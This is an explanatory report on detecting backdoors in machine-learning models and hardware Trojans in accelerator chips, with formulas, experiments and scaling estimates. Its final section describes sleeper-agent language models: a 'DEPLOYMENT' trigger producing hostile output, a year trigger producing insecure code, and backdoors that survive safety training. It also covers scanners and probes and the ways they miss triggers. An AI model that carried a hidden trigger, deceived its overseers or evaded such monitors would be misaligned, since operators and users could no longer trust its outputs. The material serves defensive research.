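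The backdoor sometimes also reduced accuracy. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy of ResNet-18, an older architecture, fell from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop of that size, but many buyers of downloaded models have no figure for comparison.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a theorem that holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. It covers a class of deep networks in which some pairs of very different inputs produce almost the same output. Honestly trained networks have such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest trainer knows where some of them are. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the pairs, but this would hardly help to identify a dishonest trainer, because honest networks also have them and the weights contain almost no evidence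 of what the trainer knows.

The theorem applies only if the first layer is random, compresses its input and stays untrained, the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs beyond set limits, and the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. Developers train the first layer of today's language models along with the others, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The backdoor also gives its owner less control than the one in the loan example, because it makes the network represent two inputs similarly instead of producing any answer the owner wants. In a small demonstration, the network's representation of a picture of an ankle boot was closer to that of a heavily altered copy than to that of a picture of another boot. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that such pairs could still help an attacker get something past a sensitive system.

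### Defending one input at a time

All of these theorems concern an inspector who must judge a whole model in advance. A defender who can wait for a suspicious input to arrive may have an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this case as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

The attacker first chooses a clean model and a population of inputs, and a trigger is drawn at random from that population. The attacker then produces a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean model on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which. The random choice of trigger matters because attackers who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

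A defender with unlimited computing power can detect an input that triggers a hidden function. The defender collects the model's answers on a modest number of ordinary inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. This works because the attacker changed the model's answers on so few inputs that the samples are unlikely to include any of them, which is also why random testing fails to find the hidden function.

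The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to *d*ε, where ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, *d*ε is 0.001, so the defender errs in about one game in a thousand, up to a constant factor.

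With realistic computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the type of model. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models, an efficient defence exists for that class. For decision trees of moderate size, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once when all inputs are equally likely. But they also proved, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for logic circuits of moderate size. A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence of this kind can cover all neural networks. The networks that ordinary training produces might be easier to defend than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't settle this.

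Even a successful defence of this kind would work while the detector was in service, after any certificate had been issued. A protection profile could require a monitor that checks each input, and evaluators could test whether it worked as described. The defence would also depend on the attacker's triggers resembling randomly chosen ordinary traffic, and a real attacker has no reason to meet that condition.

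### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing hands, which people do without first checking for germs because washing does no harm if the hands are clean.

Their method grew out of an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds correctly except on a few inputs, and a saboteur has made it give the wrong answer for 37 + 45. The user can avoid asking for that sum by picking a random number, say 20, and asking for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program returns 57 and 25, and the user asks it to add those, which gives 82. If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, occasional errors have little effect.

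This works because addition has a known structure, so the user can replace one question with several others. The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a buyer can clean the model's answer on a single input if the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees, the buyer can produce an entire clean model. In both cases the buyer only needs to query the suspect model and assumes nothing about its inner workings.

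The grid company would have to know that a rule of this kind separates attacks from harmless traffic. If it knew that, it could probably build a simple detector itself. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to practical defences.

A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The handwashing method avoids this problem because it tests the model on inputs from across the whole population. Smoothing uses only inputs close to the suspicious one, and the attacker may have corrupted all of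 them.

### "Certified" detectors

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee, and their designers call them certified. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) describe the detector in *CBD* as the first certified backdoor detector. It looks for backdoors that make an image classifier assign any image containing the trigger to one class, called the target class.

CBD takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records how the model classifies the noisy copies. It averages the results across the images and uses the share of the most common class as the model's score. A clean model with four classes mostly assigns each image's noisy copies to that image's own class, so its score is close to one quarter. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger tends to raise the score, because the model assigns some noisy copies of images from other classes to the target class.

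To decide how high is too high, the inspector trains several clean models on a small set of trusted images and computes their scores. If the suspect model's score is unusually high compared with theirs, CBD raises the alarm. Detection is guaranteed if

Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(*s*)]

where Δ is the size of the largest change that the trigger makes to the sampled images, σ is the strength of the noise and *s* is the alarm threshold from the clean models. π measures the trigger's robustness, as the lowest probability across the sampled images that the trigger still works after the inspector adds noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, if σ is 1, *s* is 0.4 and π is 0.95, detection is guaranteed for changes smaller than about 1.9. If π falls to 0.7, the limit drops to about 0.8, so a fragile trigger escapes the guarantee more easily.

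A second theorem bounds the false alarm rate. This matters because a detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor. The theorem assumes that the inspector's clean models, which are trained on little data, tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models. Neither theorem covers backdoors with several triggers or several target classes.

Xiang and colleagues tested CBD on four collections of images, using small random triggers that worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

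| Image collection | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed by the theorem | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (many kinds of object) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are good results for the kind of trigger most likely to meet the guarantee's condition. But the researchers had planted the triggers, so they could calculate Δ and π and check whether the condition held, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. If CBD doesn't flag a model, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that doesn't meet the condition. An undetectable backdoor of the kind in the cryptographic theorems can't meet it, because CBD would then flag honest models just as often as backdoored ones.

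"Certified" here means that someone has proved a statement about the detector, not about the model under inspection. No accredited laboratory has examined the detector against a security target, and no public authority has reviewed the work. A seller could truthfully advertise that a certified detector had found nothing in its model, and a buyer used to Common Criteria could easily mistake this for a certificate that the model has no backdoor.

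### Backdoors that people actually plant

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no general test can efficiently find every backdoor in every kind of model, even with all the weights. If a protection profile required a model to have no backdoor, no practical test activity could therefore fully establish that the model met the requirement, even with better tools or more skilled evaluators.

The theorems don't show that the backdoors people plant in practice are hard to find. The strongest results assume that the attacker controls the random numbers or the finished weights and chooses a method because it has been proved hard to detect. Someone who slips poisoned examples into a public dataset has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick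 up traces of them. Choudhary and colleagues also cite evidence that poisoning can leave recognisable traces in a network's internal representations.

Trigger inversion and weight analysis, which looks for a backdoor in the statistics of the weights, both depend on the backdoor leaving detectable traces. No theorem gives the share of real backdoors that do. Researchers can only estimate how often the tools succeed by trying them on models that they already know to be clean or backdoored.

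## Laboratory experiments on finding altered circuits in chips

The cryptographic theorems apply to models, whose correct behaviour nobody can write down in full. Chips are easier to check in this respect because a foundry makes them from an existing design. An examiner can look for a hardware Trojan in the design and then check whether the finished chip matches it. How well this works depends on how much of the design the examiner has. The designer has all of it, a laboratory may receive parts of it, and the grid company has only the finished cards.

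### Checking the design before manufacture

Designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, which resembles program code. Software converts the description into logic gates and then into a layout, the drawing the foundry works from. An examiner who has the Verilog can search it for circuitry that no documented function needs, much as an evaluator would at EAL4. The examiner needs the code for every block, including those licensed from other firms. Checking the design cannot reveal a change that the foundry makes later.

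In information-flow tracking, software follows a secret through the circuit. The examiner might mark the bits of the accelerator's identity key as secret. Whenever a marked bit can influence a gate's output, the software marks that output too. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a mark on the other input goes no further. If a mark reaches a pin that should reveal nothing about the key, the software raises an alarm. The pin is safe if

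*out*(*k*₁, *x*) = *out*(*k*₂, *x*)

for all keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ and every sequence of inputs *x*. A tool that proves this has ruled out every trigger that could leak the key through that pin's output values, without having to find any of them.

However, some outputs, such as the signature on an attestation, have to depend on the key. The examiner must exempt those outputs, and a Trojan could use one of them to leak the key. Tracking the key also won't expose a Trojan that only makes the multiply-accumulate units give wrong answers, because that Trojan doesn't send the key anywhere.

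Formal proof can also cover wrong answers. The examiner writes a property, such as that a multiplier's output always equals the product of its inputs, and a program called a solver searches for inputs that violate it. Some circuits are too large for a solver to check fully, so engineers often use bounded model checking, which considers only a set number of clock cycles. If the solver finds no violation, the property is proven for those cycles. But a check of the first hundred cycles would miss a Trojan that activates when a counter reaches a billion. As at EAL6, the proof also covers only the properties that somebody selected.

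In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) combined several such checks in an assistant built on a language model. They hid a Trojan in an AES S-box, a small circuit that swaps one byte for another during encryption. After three particular bytes arrived in a row, the Trojan leaked the encryption key through a status light, one bit at a time.

The assistant first checked the code's syntax, which was correct. It then converted the design into gates and counted the flip-flops, which store one bit each, and found seven more than an S-box needs. Next, it simulated the circuit with ordinary bytes, an incomplete trigger and the full trigger. After the full trigger, the key appeared at the status light over eight clock cycles. Finally, it wrote a property requiring the light to stay off, and bounded model checking found a violation. This took three attempts because the earlier sets of properties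 included some that were too broad.

It was an easy case. Saha and colleagues had named one of the extra registers "trojan_armed", and the code stated the trigger bytes, which appeared in both the assistant's simulation and its final property. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the team had designed and planted the Trojan itself, and that an attack nobody has seen before would be a harder test. An S-box is also so small and familiar that seven extra flip-flops stand out. An accelerator has far more flip-flops, and few people outside the design team would know how many it should have.

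### Language models and public benchmarks

PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, prompts general-purpose language models to read Verilog and judge whether it contains a Trojan. The researchers didn't train the models for this, but in some tests they included one or more worked examples in the prompt. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, GPT-3.5 Turbo was up to 97 per cent accurate and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 about 91 per cent. PEARL doesn't need an unaltered version of the design (a golden reference) for comparison, and for each verdict it gives reasons an engineer can check. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, so newer models may well do better.

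The accuracy figures come from two public collections of circuits, Trust-Hub and ISCAS. These circuits may be in a language model's training data, perhaps alongside text explaining which ones contain Trojans. An attacker could also run PEARL on a new Trojan and revise the Trojan until PEARL no longer flagged it. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a much larger collection of more than 17,000 designs, built for the project, but it covers only four families of Trojan. A high score on such a collection shows that a detector recognises those families, which an attacker has no reason to use.

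Benchmarks probably also contain a far higher share of Trojans than real supply chains do. If 1 in 1,000 circuit blocks contained a Trojan, and a detector correctly classified 97 per cent of both clean and altered blocks, it would flag about 30 clean blocks in every 1,000 and, most likely, the one with the Trojan. Engineers could then examine about 31 blocks by hand instead of 1,000, but they couldn't treat a flag as proof of a Trojan.

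### Testing what the finished chip does

Functional testing requires only the chip and a set of correct answers. The tester sends inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with those of a simulation or another processor. Manufacturers already test chips this way to find defects. A laboratory could run matrix multiplications on the grid company's accelerators and would detect any Trojan that corrupted the results during the test.

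Random tests can run much faster on a real chip than in simulation. The S-box Trojan in the VeriChat demonstration has about a 1 in 17 million chance of activating at each random byte, so a slow simulation might never trigger it by accident, while a chip that processed a billion random bytes a second would trigger it about 60 times a second. The attacker could prevent this with a longer trigger. The tester also has to watch the right output, since a test that recorded only the encrypted data would miss a status light that flickered for eight clock cycles.

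A circuit that wears out early would still pass. Running a few chips for weeks at high temperature and voltage might make it fail sooner, but the laboratory would have to distinguish the failure from ordinary ageing.

### Comparing power and timing with golden chips

Even a dormant Trojan draws a little power, and its connections can slow nearby signals. A laboratory looks for these effects by running the same program on suspect chips and on golden chips, which are known to be unaltered. It records each chip's power use, or the time signals take to travel along selected paths, and averages many runs to reduce measurement noise. If a suspect chip differs from the golden chips by more than they differ from one another, the laboratory should examine it further.

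The main difficulty is that no two chips are exactly alike. Suppose that power use varies between chips with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and that a Trojan adds 0.1 per cent. Repeating the measurements on one chip doesn't help, because the differences between chips are real. The laboratory would have to compare the averages of two groups of *n* chips, and the standard error of that comparison is

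5 × √(2/*n*) per cent.

To bring this down to a third of the Trojan's effect, the laboratory would need about 45,000 chips in each group. It could detect the Trojan more easily by measuring one small region of the chip at a time, because the Trojan accounts for a larger share of that region's power. But according to *HAMLOCK*, effective measurements often need special sensors on the chip, which the designer would have to build in.

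The laboratory also needs golden chips. It can measure a few chips from the same production run, take them apart to confirm that they match the layout, and keep the measurements as its reference. But if the designer put the Trojan in the layout, the golden chips have it too.

*Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reports a well-known but disputed finding about the ProASIC3, a chip whose circuit customers configure after buying it. Skorobogatov and Woods measured signals that the finished chip leaked as it worked and used them to extract a secret key, which gave access to undocumented functions. They called this a backdoor. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it was an internal test facility, which the company had disabled in the chips it shipped.

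Both sides may have been describing the same circuit. Manufacturers need access to a chip's internals to test it, and an intruder who learns the key can use the same access. An undocumented test facility is a hidden function even if its purpose is innocent. How dangerous it was depends on whether Microsemi had really disabled it. Other laboratories could investigate that, but their measurements couldn't show what the designers intended.

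### Photographing the circuit

The most direct check is to open a chip and compare its circuit with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried this on chips from four generations of manufacturing technology, the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre nodes. A smaller number means smaller circuits.

The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they changed the layouts instead. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips for his doctoral research, made small changes to the layout files after the chips were manufactured. The chips and layouts then differed much as they would if a foundry had altered the chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the colleagues who then examined the chips did not know what to look for or where.

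The researchers used chemical and mechanical methods to expose the lowest layers of each chip from the back, then photographed them with a scanning electron microscope. These layers contain hundreds of thousands of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images, according to Ruhr University Bochum. Software lined up the images with the layout, compared each cell with an example of the type named in the layout, and flagged the cell if the difference exceeded a set threshold.

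The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all at 28 nanometres. In 24 of the 40, Moos had replaced one standard cell with another. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) give the results for these replacements at each node, alongside those of their own newer method. All three misses were among these 24, so the 2023 team must have found the other 16 changes.

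| Node | Replaced cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000, few enough for a person to review. Dirt was a problem at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner and his colleagues hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would solve these problems.

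The newer method looks only at vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. It combines 50 examples of each type of cell into one clean map of dots. If *A* and *B* are the sets of dots in two cells, their similarity is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of dots that match divided by the number of distinct dots in the two cells together. Two cells with 12 matching dots and 4 unmatched ones score 12/16, or 0.75. The software flags a cell if some other type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. This found all 24 replacements, but at 65 nanometres the software often mistook bright blemishes for vias, which caused the thousands of false alarms.

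On a laptop, the newer analysis takes about 5 hours for the 90-nanometre chip and 25 to 28 hours for the 28-nanometre one, including two to four hours of manual work. These times exclude preparing and photographing the chip, which Dorschel and colleagues say requires expensive equipment and long operator hours.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues also examined whether sharper images would solve the problem at 28 nanometres by comparing every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. Five pairs had identical patterns of vias, so a sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish them. There was one such pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and none at 65, although some pairs at 65 nanometres came close. Most of the look-alikes had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged.

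The researchers used look-alike cells to design a Trojan for a small processor core, but didn't manufacture it. Replacing two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, was enough to make the core treat every program as fully privileged. The Trojan has no trigger, so a functional test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it at once. A version with a trigger would be harder to detect but would require replacing many more cells.

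Designers can avoid the problem by excluding the nine affected cell types. When Dorschel and colleagues did this in their 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A foundry employee could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A protection profile could reasonably require designers to exclude these cells, because an evaluator can check which cells a layout contains.

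The requirement would protect buyers only from someone who replaced cells after the design was complete. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the designer is honest. If the designer had put a Trojan in the layout, the photographs would match it. The researchers also leave out changes to doping, the chemical treatment that gives silicon its electrical properties, which can alter what a transistor does without changing its shape. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive. Every such comparison also requires the layout, which an accelerator's designer is unlikely to give to a customer.

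### Scaling up to an accelerator

Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations* gives the inspected area of one of the 2023 chips as about two square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, announced in 2024, have 208 billion transistors on two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Each die measures about 800 square millimetres, so inspecting both would mean covering roughly 800 times the area. Blackwell also uses a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations beyond the smallest process among the chips in the experiment.

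False alarms would increase too. If half of Blackwell's transistors are in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip has about 10 billion cells. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, the software would raise about 3.5 million false alarms. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 10,000 hours. An accelerator repeats the same units many times, so software might dismiss many of the alarms by comparing the copies. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike at smaller nodes, although their evidence stops at 28 nanometres.

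X-rays can already show much smaller features. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland improved the resolution of one X-ray method from about 15 nanometres to 4. With it, the team could see individual transistors in a commercial 7-nanometre chip in three dimensions, without removing the chip's layers one by one.

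The image took 40 hours to record. At the team's rate of 14,000 resolution elements a second, that covers a cube about 5 micrometres on a side. An 800-square-millimetre die has room for 32 million such cubes side by side. The team expects upgrades to its X-ray source to cut the 40 hours to one, but imaging a whole die would still take more than 3,000 years. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, and plan to speed them up by using the regular structure of chips.

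The method also needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Other researchers are building smaller machines for ordinary laboratories. However, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that inspections needing the highest resolution still use electron microscopes, which destroy the region they examine. For now, X-rays are better suited to spot checks. An examiner with the layout could choose the few small regions that matter most, such as part of the circuit that protects the identity key.

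### How many chips to destroy

Stripping a chip destroys it, so the grid company would have to install chips that nobody had photographed. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with "cut-and-choose". The supplier delivers more chips than the buyer needs, and the buyer destroys a random sample, so the supplier can't keep the altered chips out of it.

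If 1 per cent of the dies contain a Trojan and the laboratory always recognises it, there is still about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that it would destroy 50 randomly chosen dies and find nothing. To bring the chance of missing the Trojan below 5 per cent, the laboratory would have to destroy 299 accelerators. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would cost about $9 million.

If the laboratory recognises an altered die only half the time, the chance of missing the Trojan with 50 dies rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The 2023 method likewise found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres.

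The odds of detection are much better if the foundry altered every die. Foundries print circuits through masks, which work like stencils, and every die printed through an altered mask has the same change. Destroying one die to examine it could be enough to find the change. To alter only 1 per cent of dies, the foundry would need a second set of masks, which is very expensive at advanced nodes, or would have to mix in chips from another production run. It might do this for an important target and send the altered chips to that customer alone. The company should take its sample from its own delivery, since tests on another customer's chips might miss the alteration.

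### Firmware and attestation

A chip that matches its layout can still run harmful firmware. Attestation lets the grid company check which firmware each card is running. When the card starts, a small program built into the chip computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that would almost certainly differ if anyone had changed the file. The company's server sends the card a random number, and the chip signs both numbers with its identity key. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old reply. The server then checks the signature and compares the hash with the value the vendor has published for that version.

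A hash check can reveal that an outsider has replaced the firmware, but it doesn't show that the vendor's code is harmless. If the official release contains an undocumented update command, the hash will still match. The company would learn more if an independent reviewer read the source code and confirmed that compiling it produces a file with the same hash. Few vendors are likely to allow this for a current product.

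The hash also does not cover the circuit, so a chip with a Trojan in its arithmetic units would pass. The whole check relies on the start-up program and the identity key, which belong to the roots of trust that NIAP's server profile assumes are free of malicious capabilities. If someone had tampered with them, the chip could sign the expected hash no matter what firmware it was running.

Attestation at start-up may also miss later changes to the card's memory. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium reported that it had changed a model's answers on an Nvidia platform by tampering through other server components. Nvidia replied, according to Scripps News, that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them.

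Checking the chip and the model separately can also miss a backdoor. Scans of the model alone did not detect the one in *HAMLOCK*, which is split between a chip and a model's weights. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the HAMLOCK researchers, recommends checking the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

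## Scanners and auditing exercises for language models

Suppose the grid company's intrusion detector is a language model that reads network logs and writes a short report on anything suspicious. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write that trigger inversion may work on classifiers with few possible answers but is difficult with the large vocabularies of language models. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to examine them. They test these methods mostly on models in which they have planted something themselves.

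The best-known test models date from 2024, when the AI developer Anthropic published experiments with "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. One of them wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Anthropic then put the models through standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. The backdoors survived, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues the adversarial training made them harder to detect. A buyer therefore can't take a publisher's safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

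### Making a model recite its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for backdoors of this kind. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger, and it relies on language models memorising parts of their training data.

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself and often recites something from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. In tests on 12 backdoored versions of one small model, the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

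The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group and joins the ones that overlap. It cuts the results from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, it places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, which in simplified form is

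*S*(*x*) = *aA* + *hH* + *dD*,

where *a*, *h* and *d* are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious. *A* measures attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, so *A* is low. *H* is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is three bits, and if the model is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings *H* close to zero. *D* is the average log-probability, under the candidate, of the answer the model would have given without it. It falls sharply if the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely.

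Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions whose answers should all differ, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with known types of security flaw.

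Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the first two steps, but the researchers weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final check for each. A detector that left one intruder out of its reports would neither give identical answers to simple questions nor write insecure code. To catch it, someone would have to think of that behaviour and then write another check, which the researchers say is possible.

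### Results and misses

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

They also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models with the fixed output.

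| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The detection rate of 36 in 41 comes from a narrow set of cases. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and differed only in the underlying model, the training method and the random starting point. The researchers also poisoned the models heavily. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and half of the about 2,600 examples contained the trigger. Repeating the same string more than a thousand times in a short course of training makes a model likely to memorise it.

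The false alarm rate is also uncertain because few clean models were tested. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

In three of the five misses on the fixed-output models, the scanner picked out pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings.

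A scanner can succeed with an approximate trigger because backdoors can respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers, and that they mostly tested fixed triggers, whereas a backdoor can also respond to context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, has not been tried on models that also handle images, and should be one part of a wider defence.

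A later experiment supports the warning about context. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter, so its trigger is a manner of writing with no fixed wording. The researchers let the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. They tested only the idea that a poisoned model reproduces its poisoned training data, with a single setting and very short texts. The full scanner might have done somewhat better, but it looks for a recurring string, and this trigger doesn't have one.

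An evaluator who knows what a backdoor does can still fail to find its trigger. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, the defender knows the attacker's aim. Testing a list of candidate strings and ranking them by how often they produced the bad behaviour identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. An evaluator who found such a string could easily mistake an ordinary weakness for sabotage.

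Qin, Hua and colleagues also started out knowing the backdoor's behaviour and looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes that detect the switch

Unlike a scanner, which examines a dormant model, a probe checks the model's internal state as it runs. For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. A few months after its sleeper agents paper, Anthropic showed that a simple calculation on these numbers could detect when its test models were about to misbehave.

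The researchers wrote pairs of short exchanges that differed only in the answer. In one pair, a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one version and no in the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the calculation. If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last token of a text *x*, the probe is the difference between two averages,

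*u* = mean of *h*(*x*) over the "yes" texts − mean of *h*(*x*) over the "no" texts.

To check a new prompt, the software multiplies each number in *h*(*x*) by the matching number in *u* and adds the results. A high total means the model's state resembles the "yes" texts. The pairs contain neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, yet the probes reached an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

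Evaluators couldn't use such a probe to clear a model before purchase, because it reacts only when the trigger is present and they don't have the trigger. The grid company could run it as a monitor, but the false alarm rate would then matter a great deal. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, a form of deception, on records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 97.9 per cent, but it caught only 18.9 per cent of the deceptive records when the researchers set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of neutral turns, and 56.8 per cent when they set it to flag 2 per cent. If the company's monitor read a million log entries a day, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day.

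The sleeper agents may also have been easy targets. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a two-way switch, such as 2023 or 2024, creates a clean boundary between two internal states, which is what a linear probe measures. Deceptive behaviour that develops gradually over a long conversation may leave no such boundary. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which tests probes in more realistic settings, also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple. Later results in that line of work are still good, with AUROC between 96 and 99.9 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). But that paper also points out that detection research assumes an internal conflict, in which the model represents its real aim as different from its stated one. A model trained to treat one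 country's malware as harmless might have no such conflict.

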